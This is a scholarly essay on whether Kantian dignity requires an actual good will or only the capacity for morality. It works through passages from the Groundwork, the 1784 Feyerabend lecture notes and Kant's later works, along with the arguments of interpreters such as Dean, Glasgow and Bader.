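# Does Kantian dignity require a good will or the capacity for morality?

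## Two claims about value and three readings of humanity

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) was a Prussian philosopher who held that moral requirements are requirements of reason, and that they apply to every being that can reason about what to do, whatever it wants. He laid out the basis of this theory in the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, a short and difficult book published in 1785. Its best-known idea, that nobody may use another person as a mere means, is now part of everyday moral talk. Scholars cite Kant by volume and page of the standard German edition, the Academy edition, so 4:393 is page 393 of volume 4.

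Two claims in the *Groundwork* are hard to reconcile. At 4:393 Kant says that nothing in the world, or even outside it, is good without limitation except a good will. At 4:428–429 he says that every rational being exists as an end in itself, and he tells the reader to treat the humanity in every person accordingly. But many people seem to have humanity, whatever exactly it is, without having a good will. Either something besides a good will has the highest kind of worth, or humanity belongs to fewer people than one would think, or the two claims are about different kinds of worth. Scholars still dispute which of these Kant meant and which he should have meant.

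### The good will and the motive of duty

A good will here is the will of someone committed to putting moral principles above contrary desires. It has little to do with being warm-hearted or vaguely meaning well. Kant has in mind a person who uses every available means, rather than merely wishing, and he says that even if this effort achieved nothing, the good will would still shine like a jewel (4:394).

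Kant counts intelligence, wit, judgment, courage, perseverance, power, wealth, honour, health and even happiness as good only with qualification, because each can become harmful in a person whose will is bad. He includes self-control and calm reflection too, because they make a scoundrel more dangerous and, he thinks, more abominable in our eyes.

People value health and happiness for their own sake, as they do the good will. Christine Korsgaard, in her introduction to Mary Gregor's translation of Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1998), explains that the good will differs in having a value that no outside circumstance can undercut. She imagines a man who hurries to rescue an enemy at considerable risk to himself. He may fail or die, and the attempt may have been hopeless from the start, yet we still honor what he did. We would feel quite differently if we learned that he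 had expected a reward and had no idea of the danger, because the special value lies in the principle on which he acted.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* makes two claims about the value of a good will. First, it is never rational to trade a good will's commitment to morality for some other good, whereas it is better to give up wit if wit requires cruelty. Second, anything else is worth having only on the condition that one has this commitment. Kant even says that an impartial observer could take no pleasure in the unbroken prosperity of someone without a trace of a good will.

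Whether a will is good therefore depends heavily on motive. The standard example is Kant's shopkeeper (4:397), who charges everyone the same fixed price, so that a child can buy from him as cheaply as anyone else. He serves his customers honestly because his business depends on it, and that motive is not enough for a good will. He acts in conformity with duty, meaning that he does what duty requires. To act from duty, he would have to do it because it is right.

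The shopkeeper's ulterior motive is plain. A harder case is the sympathetic person who enjoys making others happy. Kant calls such conduct amiable and says it deserves praise, but he denies that it has true moral worth. On his account, the man's action acquires that worth only when grief has extinguished all his sympathy and he rouses himself from his numbness to help anyway (4:398). Many readers find this repellent, especially as applied to friends and family. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant's defenders reply that he was asking which consideration decides the matter when a person deliberates, and that someone with a good will can also have plenty of warm feeling. The reply seems fair, though scholars still disagree about whether Kant wanted something stricter.

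The shopkeeper example also bears on the question of dignity. If two shopkeepers charge the same prices, one honest from duty and the other because honesty is good for business, only the first displays a good will. Customers could not tell which one that is from the prices.

### Ends in themselves, dignity and autonomy

Kant reaches the second claim by asking what could support a categorical imperative, a command that holds whatever one's desires are. Most practical advice is hypothetical. For example, "do not lie, if you want to keep your reputation" does not apply to anyone who does not care about their reputation. A categorical command forbids lying even where it would bring no discredit at all (4:441).

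A categorical imperative cannot be based on things that people want, because those things have worth only while people want them. Kant therefore says that if there is a categorical imperative, there must be an end in itself, something whose existence has absolute worth. An end in itself gives every rational agent a reason to respect it, whatever that agent wants. Kant then asserts that rational beings, which he calls persons, are ends in themselves (4:428). He calls beings without reason things. Part of his supporting argument is only a postulate, and he promises to give grounds for it in the book's last section.

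This leads to the Formula of Humanity, the command to treat humanity in any person, yourself included, always also as an end and never merely as a means (4:429). The word "merely" matters because everybody regularly uses other people. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a passenger uses a taxi driver as a means of transport, much as one might use a horse, but the driver has chosen this work and could agree to the arrangement, say by accepting a fare. By contrast, Kant says that when someone borrows money on a promise he knows he will not keep, the lender could not possibly share in the purpose for which the borrower is using him (4:429–430).

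An end in this sense is first of all a limit, something one must not act against, rather than something to produce, like the house a builder is working on. Kant argues that if other people really count as ends, I must also make their ends my own as far as I can (4:430). A being that is an end in itself therefore has a claim to others' restraint and to some of their help. This report calls having these claims "full standing".

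A few pages later, Kant writes that whatever has a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while whatever is above all price and has no equivalent has a dignity (4:434). Skill and hard work have a market price. Wit and a lively imagination have what Gregor translates as a "fancy price", since they please people who do not need them for anything. Kant's examples of what has dignity are keeping promises and benevolence from principle (4:435), which are moral conduct rather than general human abilities. These examples fit poorly with the view that persons have dignity however they behave, though examples alone do not define dignity.

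Kant goes on to say that autonomy is the ground of dignity (4:436). He uses the word to mean that the will is a law to itself (4:440), rather than in the common modern sense of being free to run one's own life. A rational being is subject only to laws that it gives itself and that could also hold for every other rational being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a free state, whose laws have authority over the citizens because the citizens made them, unlike the laws of an occupying power. The comparison also shows an ambiguity, because a citizen can help make a law and then break it. A person might have the autonomy that grounds dignity simply by being able to give moral law, or only by living by it.

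### Where the two claims collide

Suppose that humanity is something people of bad will also have, such as the ability to reason about what to do. By the second claim, this ability has absolute worth in a scoundrel as much as in anyone else. But by the first claim, nothing about the scoundrel is good without limitation, because he lacks a good will. The ability also looks uncomfortably like the understanding and judgment that Kant had already listed as limited goods.

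In *Humanity as a Duty to Oneself*, Fasoro (2019) asks why Kant credits humanity with absolute value if the good will is the only good without qualification. In his review of Richard Dean's *The Value of Humanity in Kant's Moral Theory* (2006), Patrick Frierson writes that one wants to keep the highest value for the good will, but also to extend respect to all human beings, or at least to all who can govern themselves.

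The two claims contradict each other only if we add the premise that whatever is an end in itself must also be good without limitation. Dean accepts something close to this premise and concludes that humanity is a good will. Frierson thinks we can do without it. On the view he sketches, the capacity for choice is always an end, so everyone must respect it in all circumstances, but it is not always good, because a person who uses it for evil is an evil person. We may therefore refuse to hand a murderer a gun, but we may not torture him into giving up his plan. When a person has a good will, their choices deserve respect as well as their capacity for choice.

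This position is coherent and removes the formal conflict, but it may not be Kant's. It requires "absolute worth" at 4:428 and "good without limitation" at 4:393 to name two different things, and Kant doesn't say in either passage that they do. Defenders of the capacity for morality face a similar difficulty, since a capacity that someone never uses is not a good will either. They can reply that the capacity is closely tied to the good will because it is what makes a good will possible. According to Frierson, the most common solution appeals to some such tie.

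### Three readings

On the end-setting reading, humanity is the power to choose and organise ends by reason, whether or not those ends are moral. On the moral-capacity reading, humanity is the capacity to recognise moral law and act from it, even if a person never uses that capacity. On the good-will reading, humanity is an actual good will, not just the capacity for one.

Fasoro assigns the first reading to Korsgaard and Allen Wood, the second to Oliver Sensen and Thomas Hill among others, and the third to Dean. He sides with Dean but concedes that Dean's position has far fewer adherents than Sensen's. The boundaries between the readings are less clear than the labels suggest. In Frierson's summary, Dean places the rival views on a scale from the bare power to set ends, through the ability to compare ends and fit them into a system, to the capacity to act morally, and he calls them all minimal.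 A defender of the moral capacity would instead draw the main line between being clever about one's ends and being capable of morality at all. The second and third readings both deny that reasoning well and choosing one's ends are enough to give a being dignity.

The readings also differ over what respect is. In 1977 Stephen Darwall distinguished appraisal respect, which people earn by doing well against some standard, from recognition respect, which they get for being something, as a dean does for being the dean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the respect that Kant demands for humanity is closer to recognition and does not rise and fall with performance. That fits easily with the view that humanity is a capacity, but it is harder to reconcile with the good-will reading, since a good will looks a lot like an achievement. Dean therefore has to explain why respecting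 a good will does not amount to grading people's conduct.

On all three readings, "humanity" means the feature of persons that calls for treating them as ends, not the human species. Kant speaks of "the human being, and in general every rational being" (4:428), and he had already said that the command not to lie holds for other rational beings as well as for humans (4:389). Whether a being is born human therefore does not settle whether it has this feature, and the question is open for any being that reasons, including an artificial one.

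### Four beings

Four cases help show where the readings may differ. The first is a conscientious adult who sets ends, understands what morality requires and is committed to putting it first, so she has humanity if anyone does.

The second is a committed wrongdoer, as opposed to a decent person who has a lapse. He plans carefully, knows that what he does is wrong, and has settled on doing it anyway. He has the power to set ends and, on most accounts, the capacity to act morally, but no good will.

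The third is a newborn. She has done nothing wrong, but she sets no ends by reason, recognises no law and has no commitments. Her status under both the end-setting and moral-capacity readings depends on whether we say she already has the relevant capacity in undeveloped form or has only the prospect of having it later.

The fourth is a skilled reasoner that is never motivated by morality. It has the shopkeeper's attitude throughout its life. It sets and ranks ends, finds excellent means to them, and behaves honestly whenever honesty serves its ends. It may never harm anyone, and it may be able to say correctly what duty requires. But it has never done anything because it thought duty required it. It therefore has no good will, though it clearly can set ends. It may have a capacity for morality that it never uses, or it may have no such capacity, and someone could watch its behaviour for a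 long time without finding out which.

Kant's own theory may leave little room for the second possibility. He argued that a rational will free from outside causes must also be autonomous, and so must stand under moral law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a doubt about this inference, since such a will might follow only the principles of instrumental rationality, which guide an agent in achieving its ends.

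## 1784 and 1785: Kant's lectures on natural right and the Groundwork

In 1784, while he was working on the *Groundwork*, Kant gave a course on natural right, the rights and duties people have whether or not any state has made them law. Notes by a student, Gottfried Feyerabend, survive. Bacin points out in *End in Itself, Freedom, and Autonomy* (2020) that their introduction contains the first uses of "end in itself" and "autonomy" in Kant's lectures on practical philosophy that scholars can date with any precision.

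The notes are imperfect evidence. A student took them, and no other set from the same course survives for comparison. The publisher of a newer text says, in a synopsis on the bookseller Blackwell's site, that the version in volume 27 of the Academy edition has many misprints that distort the meaning. Kant's *Naturrecht Feyerabend* (2024) is a separate critical edition of the surviving transcript.

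Kant also had a limited purpose. The textbook for the course, by Gottfried Achenwall, derived right from God's command, which aims at the happiness of his creatures. Kant wanted to base right on freedom instead. Bacin argues that Kant was trying to explain the basis of right in the introduction, and that readers should not expect it to provide a complete foundation for morality.

### Freedom and reason in the lectures

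Kant begins by saying that things in nature have value only as means. His example is the moon, which has value for us because it lights the earth and causes the tides (*Natural Right Course Lecture Notes by Feyerabend*, trans. Rauscher and Westphal, 2016). People serve as means too, as when a mason builds my house. But I also serve the mason as a means to earn money, and if I make a contract with a servant, he has to will it as well (27:1319). Kant says that the inner worth of human beings rests on their freedom, which means that each has a will of his own. In his view, animals have a will, but it is nature's will and not their own (27:1320).

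He then gives a regress argument. One thing in nature is a means to another, that to a third, and the series never finishes unless something is an end in itself (27:1321). Happiness cannot be that thing, because it has value only if the existence of the person who is happy has value. Saying that God wanted human beings to exist does not help either, because one can then ask why God's existence has value. Kant adds that if someone leaves money with me and I refuse to return it because I could do more good with it, I am using him as a means along with his money.

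Kant then makes the claim that matters most for this dispute, that only rational beings can be ends in themselves, but "not because they have reason, but because they have freedom" (27:1321, as quoted in English in Fasoro's *Kant on the Dignity of Autonomy and Respect for the Moral Law*, 2019). A Portuguese translation, Kant's *Direito Natural Feyerabend* (2010), has the same contrast, so it does not depend on one translator. The sentence is misleading when quoted alone, because a few lines later Kant says that a being without reason cannot be an end in itself either, since it could not be conscious of its own existence or reflect on it. Bacin therefore concludes that reason is necessary but not sufficient. Kant calls freedom the sufficient condition (27:1322), which is consistent with reason being necessary because he thinks that a free being must have reason.

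Kant supports the claim with a thought experiment. Nature achieves by instinct in animals what human reason achieves only by long detours. Nature could have organised our reason by natural laws too, so that people taught themselves to read and invented all sorts of arts according to fixed rules. Our will would then not be our own, and Kant says we would be no better than animals.

This rules out the view that intelligence alone gives a being dignity, but not yet the end-setting reading. A defender of that reading can reply that the creature in the thought experiment sets no ends, since nature sets them for it, and that freedom consists in choosing ends. Kumar reports in *Kant on the Ground of Human Dignity* (2021) that Paul Guyer, who thinks freedom is the ultimate source of dignity, describes the capacity to set ends as a fundamental manifestation of freedom. Whether the reply succeeds depends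 on whether Kant means the weaker freedom to choose one thing or another, or the stronger freedom needed to follow the moral law. Kumar finds it unclear which one Guyer means.

Kant seems to mean more than the weaker kind of freedom. After calling freedom sufficient, he asks under what condition a free being can be an end in itself, and answers that freedom must itself be a law (27:1322). That sounds like the autonomy of the *Groundwork*, but Bacin warns against reading the whole later theory into the phrase. He thinks that being a law to oneself means little more here than independence from foreign determination, and that the idea of a will that makes law through its own principles of action is missing. The lectures therefore only mildly favour the moral-capacity reading over bare end-setting.

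The lectures count more heavily against the good-will reading. Kant says that every human being is an end (27:1319). He also says that human beings can choose good or evil, so that a good will is contingent in them but not in God (27:1323). If only people with a good will were ends in themselves, it would be contingent which human beings were ends, and Kant could not have said that all of them are. He also says that virtue has a dignity whether or not anyone can practise it (27:1324). So he already ascribes dignity both to human beings in general and to moral goodness, as he would again in the Groundwork a year later.

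Fasoro argues against inferring from freedom a dignity that holds without further conditions, because freedom presupposes law and Kant regards lawless freedom as frightful. In the lectures, Kant illustrates this fear with Robinson Crusoe, who finds a human footprint after years alone and can no longer sleep, since a person without law is more to be feared than any wild animal (27:1320). However, Kant uses the example to explain why freedom needs limits that apply to everyone. He does not say that a person who oversteps those limits stops being an end.

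### Rational nature as an end in itself

In the *Groundwork* Kant drops the comparison between an end in itself and a first cause. Some commentators think the regress argument gave him good reason to drop it. The 2021 article *Kants subjektivistische Begründung von Moral und Freiheit im Naturrecht Feyerabend* reads the argument as resting on the subjective needs of finite human reason, which would be a poor basis for a command that binds every rational being. Moledo (2023), in *Kants teleologische Überlegungen zur Menschenwürde in der Vorlesung über Naturrecht Feyerabend*, thinks the argument starts from an idea of purposes in nature that causes trouble for Kant's ethics, but that its central idea survived. Bacin answers the first objection by arguing that the need to complete such a series belongs to reason as such, not just to human reason.

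In the *Groundwork*, Kant argues by elimination (4:428). He finds that none of the things we desire, the desires themselves, or beings without reason has more than conditional worth, which leaves persons. He then grounds the principle in the claim that rational nature exists as an end in itself (4:429). Each human being necessarily thinks of his own existence in this way. Every other rational being does so too, on the same rational ground, and so the principle holds objectively. Kant presents this last step as a postulate and promises grounds for it in the book's final section, where he discusses freedom. Bacin takes this promise to point to a direct link between the end in itself and freedom. Kant pursues that link in the lectures, he says, but leaves it in the background in the *Groundwork* because his larger task there is to explain autonomy and ground moral obligation in it.

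In *Glasgow's Conception of Kantian Humanity*, a reply to a critic, Dean complains that commentators count every mention of "rational nature" in favour of whatever reading they already hold. The phrase could refer to theoretical reason, the power of choice, the power to give oneself moral law, or the condition of someone who actually governs her choices by that law. Dean's complaint is fair, so we cannot decide between end-setting and moral capacity from 4:429 alone.

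The passage is harder to reconcile with the good-will reading, because Kant says "every rational being" and not every rational being has a good will. Bader makes this point in *The dignity of humanity* and adds that Kant, who opened the book by praising the good will above everything else, does not list it among the candidates when he searches for an end in itself. Bader explains that the candidates all already exist, whereas each person has to bring about a good will in himself. This argument from silence is not conclusive, since Dean could say that the good will is included under persons, but he would still have to explain why Kant wrote "every".

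### "Capable of morality"

The passage on price and dignity belongs to Kant's account of the kingdom of ends, an ideal community whose members are all ends in themselves and make the laws they are subject to. He says morality consists in relating all action to the lawgiving that makes such a community possible. This lawgiving must be found in every rational being and be able to arise from its will (4:434). The definition combines actual conduct with something every rational being has.

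Interpreters have long argued over two sentences at 4:435. In the first, Kant calls morality the only condition under which a rational being can be an end in itself. In the second, he concludes that only "morality, and humanity insofar as it is capable of morality" has dignity.

The first of these sentences better supports the good-will reading. If "morality" means actual moral commitment, a committed wrongdoer fails the condition and is not an end in itself. According to Kumar, Oliver Sensen goes further and treats morality as a sufficient condition of dignity. Kumar objects that it may be only a necessary one, and the word "alone" supports him. But even a necessary condition would exclude the wrongdoer if it requires actual commitment. Anyone who bases dignity on the capacity for morality therefore has to say that a being meets the condition if it can give itself the law, whether or not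 it obeys.

The second sentence makes that defence plausible. Joshua Glasgow, the critic whom Dean is answering, rests much of his case on the word "capable". In Dean's account of the 2007 article, Glasgow takes the end in itself to be any being with practical reason and the power of choice, including one that never uses its moral capacity. The sentence's structure is also relevant, since Kant names morality, adds humanity, and then qualifies humanity. That qualification would be odd if humanity were a good will, because Kant would be naming the same thing twice, and it would be unnecessary if setting ends were enough for dignity.

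Dean first replies that Glasgow reads one word in isolation, and that its context settles the matter. The surrounding lines, which give promise-keeping and benevolence as examples, are about people who act on moral principles, and Kant praises the attitude of mind behind such conduct. Kant begins the next paragraph by asking what entitles a morally good disposition, or virtue, to make such high claims.

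It would do so if Kant had stopped at the question. He answers (4:435–436) that a good disposition gives a rational being a share in making universal law, and so makes it fit to be a member of a possible kingdom of ends. He adds that the being's own nature, as an end in itself, had already destined it for that membership. On the most natural reading, the being was an end in itself before it acquired the good disposition. Dean is right that Kant is discussing moral goodness in these lines and gives it dignity, but it does not follow that nothing else has dignity.

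Dean also argues that the German adjective *fähig* and noun *Fähigkeit*, like "capable" and "capacity", often refer to an ability that someone has realised or demonstrated. This is true of phrases like "a capable surgeon", which doesn't describe someone who merely could have studied medicine. But Kant writes *derselben fähig*, "capable of it", and when the word takes an object it usually describes what someone can do. A man can be capable of murder without having killed anyone. Even a demonstrated ability to be moral would not amount to the good will that Dean's reading requires, because someone who acted from duty for years and then settled into a life of fraud has demonstrated that ability but has no good will.

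The most general reply does not depend on Kant's wording. Dean argues that if the bare capacity for good character had the highest possible value even when undeveloped, there would be no reason to develop it into actual good character. Kant plainly thinks there is such a reason, so the bare capacity cannot have the highest value.

One answer draws on Bader, who distinguishes a status, which calls for respect, from a value, which calls for promotion. A wrongdoer's humanity can have its full status, so that nobody may torture or deceive him, even though he lacks a good will, which he ought to bring about. His reason to become good comes from the goodness of a good will, not from any lack of status. Glasgow similarly distinguishes moral status from goodness, but Dean denies that Kant accepted any such distinction, so this answer will not persuade him.

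Another answer avoids that dispute. Dean assumes that the only reason to develop a capacity is to add value to it. Suppose a woman has promised to return a borrowed book. Her reason to return it is that she promised, and she does not first need to find out whether returning it would make her more valuable. The capacity for morality includes the ability to recognise reasons like this one. Anyone who has it therefore already has reasons to act well, and to become the sort of person who reliably does, however much or little the capacity is worth when it is not exercised. Given this, I do not see how Dean's argument can succeed.

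The argument does work against someone who values the capacity only for what it may become, as one might value an acorn for the sake of the oak. The oak should then be worth more than the acorn, and an acorn that will certainly rot should be worth very little. A defender of the moral capacity who says only that it makes a good will possible is open to this objection, and needs to explain what gives the capacity its standing in a person who will never use it.

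One might also accept both halves of Kant's sentence. Kumar suggests that morality and humanity ground dignity together, and criticizes those who ground it only in the capacity for morality, because Kant says that morality also has dignity. Fasoro, in *‘True dignity’ and ‘respect-worthiness’*, distinguishes an "entitled dignity", which everyone has through the capacity for morality, from a "true dignity", which people achieve by obeying the moral law. He compares entitled dignity to a university place given under an affirmative action scheme. The student is admitted, but must then show that she deserves to stay.

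Distinguishing two kinds of dignity would explain why Kant mentions both morality and a capacity for it. But the university comparison implies that the basic kind can be lost, and Fasoro says that a person can forfeit it by misusing his freedom. That is hard to reconcile with 4:429, where Kant says that every rational being is an end in itself. The distinction also relies on wording from elsewhere in Kant's works and lectures, not on anything he says at 4:435.

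### Autonomy and the end that nobody produces

Kant then argues that nothing has any worth except what the law determines for it. The lawgiving that determines all worth must therefore have dignity, and so autonomy is the ground of the dignity of human nature and of every rational nature (4:436). This passage is the strongest evidence in the book against grounding dignity in the mere capacity to set ends. If the moral law determines what has worth, choosing an end gives the end worth only if the choice is compatible with that law. A being that could choose ends but could not give itself a moral law would lack the autonomy in which Kant grounds dignity.

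The passage is less decisive between the other two readings. Kant speaks of "every rational nature", which suggests that a person who breaks the law still takes part in giving it, like the lawbreaking citizen. A defender of the good-will reading can point to 4:434, where Kant speaks of the dignity of a rational being who obeys no law except one that he also gives himself. That description could equally fit someone who does obey his own law or someone over whom no other law has authority.

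At 4:437 Kant calls the end in itself a self-standing end, as opposed to one to be produced. Glasgow and Bader both use this to argue against identifying humanity with a good will, since a good will seems to be something one has to produce. Dean answers that Kant is only contrasting the end in itself with ordinary goals, which people adopt because they happen to desire some result. This answer is partly convincing, since a conscientious woman's good will already exists and the people around her need only respect it.

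The continuation of the passage is harder to reconcile with Dean's reading. Kant says that this self-standing end can only be the subject of all possible ends, because that subject is also the subject of a *possible* absolutely good will. Defenders of the end-setting reading could cite the phrase "subject of all possible ends", which sounds like a description of someone who sets ends. Yet Kant bases the subject's standing on its connection with a possible good will. This is the closest he comes in the *Groundwork* to stating the moral-capacity reading outright.

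### The ideal will at 4:440

Dean also relies on a passage where Kant says that, although duty involves subjection to a law, we see a certain sublimity and dignity in the person who fulfils all his duties (4:440). Kant then says that the proper object of respect is an ideal will, one that acts only on principles fit to be universal law. Dean takes this as a sign that humanity in the *Groundwork* is already a moral ideal for which people should strive, and not a minimal kind of rationality that everyone has.

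If full standing required fulfilling all one's duties, hardly anyone would qualify. Dean cannot take the line quite literally either, because his own standard is commitment, which a decent person can keep through an occasional lapse. Kant also explains, as Kumar emphasises, that a person has this sublimity insofar as he gives the law and is subject to it only for that reason, not insofar as he is subject to it.

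Kant describes the ideal will as one that is possible for us, and he closes the paragraph by saying that the dignity of humanity consists in the capacity to give universal law, on condition of also being subject to it. His word for "capacity" is *Fähigkeit*, which Dean says can mean a realised ability. If dignity requires a good will, the word would have to mean that here too, even though Kant has just described the ideal will as possible. A person can also be subject to a law without obeying it.

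### What the early texts settle

These texts mostly count against the reading on which the capacity to set ends is enough for dignity. Kant's remark that freedom, not reason, makes a being an end is compatible with this reading, as is his appeal to rational nature at 4:429. But the qualification at 4:435 would be pointless if every being that can set ends had dignity, and at 4:436 he grounds dignity in the giving of moral law. Defenders of the end-setting reading can answer only by arguing that whoever can set ends can also give moral law, in which case it covers the same beings as the moral-capacity reading. Dean reports that Korsgaard, Wood and Glasgow draw their main support for the end-setting reading from *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797).

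The evidence is more mixed on whether dignity requires a good will or only the capacity for morality, and Dean concedes that Kant is not perfectly consistent about what the end in itself is. Kant's examples of what has dignity, the first sentence quoted from 4:435, and the description of the person who fulfils all his duties favour the good will. The universal claims of 1784 and 4:429, the reference to a possible good will at 4:437, and the capacity named at 4:440 favour the capacity. The second group seems stronger to me because in those passages Kant is saying who is an end in itself and why. In most of the first group he is praising moral goodness, which a defender of the capacity can also do. If so, the committed wrongdoer, who knows the law he breaks, keeps his full standing.

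## 1788 to 1798: reason without morality in Kant's later works

In the thirteen years after the *Groundwork*, Kant repeatedly returned to the relation between setting ends and giving moral law. In some passages he says that reason adds nothing to a being's worth if it only serves desire. In others he calls the power to set ends the mark of humanity. In one footnote he describes a being that reasons superbly but has no inkling of morality. Some of his best-known interpreters think his theory rules out such a being.

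### Reason in the service of desire

In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant distinguishes whether something is pleasant or painful from whether it is good or evil. He sides with the Stoic who cried out during an attack of gout that he would never call the pain an evil (5:60). The pain worsened the man's condition but did not lessen his worth as a person, whereas a single lie would have lessened it. Kant also imagines someone who enjoys pestering peaceable people and is finally beaten for it. The beating is bad for him, yet everyone approves of it, and Kant thinks that even the person beaten must admit that it is just (5:61).

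Kant says that because human beings have needs, they must use reason to look after their happiness. But if reason served only this purpose, having it would not raise a human being in worth above mere animality (5:61–62). It would only be a different means, provided by nature, of doing what instinct does in animals. Kant says that we also have reason for a higher purpose, which is to judge what is good or evil in itself and to make that judgment the supreme condition of our judgments about happiness.

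A defender of the end-setting reading can object that planning a career or collecting butterflies is very different from what instinct does for a wolf. Kant would not have been persuaded, because he argues earlier in the book that all principles based on an object of desire, whether refined or crude, belong under the single heading of self-love, or one's own happiness (5:22). A reader who rejects this sweeping claim can also resist the conclusion, but the passage is still fairly clear evidence of what Kant himself believed.

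Later in the same book Kant says that the origin worthy of duty is personality, which he defines as freedom from the mechanism of nature, considered as the power of a being subject to pure practical laws that its own reason gives (5:87). People can use everything else in creation merely as a means, but a human being, like every rational creature, is an end in itself because he is the subject of the moral law. Kant says that this status limits even what God may will for his rational creatures, since they are ends in themselves only through their personality.

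The word "alone" rules out cleverness or choice as another basis for the same standing. Kant also says that a human being is unholy enough, but that the humanity in his person must be holy to him. This seems to distinguish a person's character from the humanity in him, a distinction the good-will reading cannot easily make. But Kant uses "holy" for a will that never departs from the moral law, so Dean could answer that someone with a good will is also unholy whenever she lapses.

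Dean draws on a different part of the book, where Kant says that the moral law first determines the concept of the good (5:64). Dean takes this to mean that all value comes down to what an agent would choose if she recognised the principles of prudence and morality. This view rules out the separate category of moral status that Glasgow needs, which a being could have without being good. Dean may well be right that Kant had one account of value, but it would not follow that only good people are ends in themselves. A rational agent might always have reason to respect a power of moral choice, including in someone who misuses it.

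### The price of setting ends

In the Doctrine of Virtue (*Metaphysische Anfangsgründe der Tugendlehre*), part of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant discusses dignity in a section against servility. He says that a human being, as part of nature, is of slight importance and has the ordinary value of an animal. Understanding gives him something more than the animals have, and he can set himself ends, but even this gives him only an external value for his usefulness (6:434). This value makes one person worth more than another, like goods for sale, and Kant adds that money is worth more than either person.

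Kant contrasts this with what human beings are as persons, whose own reason can tell them what morality requires. In that respect, he holds, no price can measure their worth. A person has a dignity by which he exacts respect from all other rational beings, and he can value himself as their equal (6:434–435).

This is Kant's most direct statement against the end-setting reading. He says that the ability to set ends gives people a price, not dignity. He also hints that this is because people differ in how well they plan and pursue things, so the ability ranks some above others, whereas dignity is supposed to make them equal.

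Kant could be read as discussing only natural talent here, not the free choice of ends. This reading has some support, since earlier in the same work he calls having any end an act of freedom and not an effect of nature (6:385). But even on this reading, setting ends is not a source of dignity independent of the capacity for morality. Kant thinks that a free being is under moral law, so a being that freely set ends would also have that capacity.

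The same section is also evidence against the good-will reading, though less directly. Kant traces our highest self-esteem to our capacity for inner lawgiving, and he calls the dignity that goes with it *unverlierbar*, or impossible to lose (6:436). Since a good will can be lost, this dignity does not seem to depend on having one. Kant does say on the previous page that a human being must not forfeit the respect he can demand from others (6:435), which sounds as if he could lose his standing through bad conduct. The most likely explanation is that a servile man loses other people's respect, or his right to complain about them, but keeps the dignity he has failed to stand up for.

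One late passage seems to set a much lower threshold for dignity. *Rationality, Animality, and Human Nature* quotes Kant's remark in his anthropology that the ability to have the representation "I" raises human beings infinitely above everything else on earth and makes each of them a person, different in rank and dignity. If self-awareness were enough, a reasoner with no moral motives could have dignity. But in *The Metaphysics of Morals* Kant had distinguished psychological personality, the ability to be conscious of one's identity over time, from moral personality, the freedom of a rational being under moral laws (6:223). The anthropology is a book about what human beings are like, so it seems safer to read the remark as describing how persons differ from animals on earth than as a new theory of what gives them dignity.

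### The mark of humanity

The passages that favour the end-setting reading come from the introduction to the Doctrine of Virtue, where Kant argues that everyone has a duty to perfect himself. A man must raise himself from animality "more and more toward humanity", which alone enables him to set himself ends (6:387). A few pages later, Kant says that the capacity to set an end, any end whatsoever, characterises humanity as distinguished from animality (6:392).

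Kahn's *Reconsidering RGV, AA 06:26n and the meaning of 'Humanity'* (2013) reports further evidence that interpreters give for this view. According to Kahn, Kant divides the predisposition to humanity into two parts in the *Anthropology* (7:322–324). The technical part includes learned skills and the deliberation people use for whatever ends they have. The pragmatic part lets them compare their ends and organise them into the system they call happiness. Kant does not mention morality in describing either part.

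Dean answers that Kant is only distinguishing humans from animals at 6:387 and 6:392, and that the surrounding pages support the good-will reading. In both places Kant adds that we also have a duty to develop a commitment to morality. Both duties come from a single duty to perfect what belongs to humanity (6:386), and Dean finds it hard to see how a duty to become morally good could come from humanity unless humanity included moral commitment.

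The first half of this answer is persuasive, because a feature can distinguish a kind of being without giving it dignity. A border guard identifies travellers by their faces, but their faces don't give them the right to enter. Kant probably did not mean 6:392 as a statement about the ground of dignity, since he says in the same book that setting ends gives a human being only a value for use.

The second half proves less than Dean wants. A duty to become good makes sense if humanity includes the capacity for morality, just as a duty to train a talent makes sense for someone who has the talent. It does not require that the person already be good. Kant also says at 6:387 that a man should develop himself so as to be worthy of the humanity that dwells within him. So a man can have humanity without being worthy of it, which would be a strange thing to say if his humanity were his good will.

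Dean has some evidence that Kant also uses "humanity" for a goal. The phrase "toward humanity" implies that we have not yet reached it, and in the *Religion* Kant speaks of an ideal of humanity, meaning the moral perfection possible for a being in this world, which we must strive to reach (6:61). Apparently he used one word for both an endowment and its perfection. Similarly, "musician" can mean anyone who plays or someone who plays as one should. The Formula of Humanity commands us to respect the humanity in every person, and only the endowment is in everyone.

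### Absolute worth and the final end of the world

Outside the *Groundwork*, the text that best supports the good-will reading is in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). Kant asks there what could be the final end of creation, something that would give the world's existence a point. He rejects happiness and knowledge of the world, and answers that a human being's existence can have absolute worth only through a good will (5:443). He says that a man without a good will is a contemptible object when we consider what he is like within, even if he has great talent and uses it so actively that he benefits both himself and the community.

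Dean rightly complains that scholars seldom cite this passage. Its wording is close to what Kant had said about ends in themselves in 1785, and the talented man it describes is a useful member of society, not a villain. If only a good will gives a human being absolute worth, and an end in itself has absolute worth, Dean's conclusion looks hard to avoid.

In a footnote a few pages later, though, Kant says that the final end of creation is the human being *under* moral laws, not the human being who behaves in accordance with them (5:448). He says he chose the preposition deliberately, because making obedient people the final end would imply that a creator could make people obey, and we do not know this. He adds that we think we see traces of wisdom in the world even when a wicked man receives his deserved punishment before he dies. So the wicked man is among the beings under moral laws, although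 his happiness is not part of the purpose of the world.

At 5:443 Kant plainly says that an evil person lacks something of absolute worth, and the footnote does not change that. But it shows that he distinguished standing under the moral law from obeying it, and that he chose the broader description when he wanted to be exact. What justifies the existence of a world is also a different question from what a person is owed. A person might do nothing to justify a world's existence and still have a claim not to be tortured.

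Kant's harshest words about lost dignity are for liars. He says that a person who lies throws away and, as it were, annihilates his dignity as a human being, and has even less worth than a thing, because a thing is at least of some use (6:429). Taken literally, this would be too strict even for Dean, whose standard allows an occasional lapse. The words "as it were" suggest that Kant did not mean it literally.

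### The vicious and the morally dead

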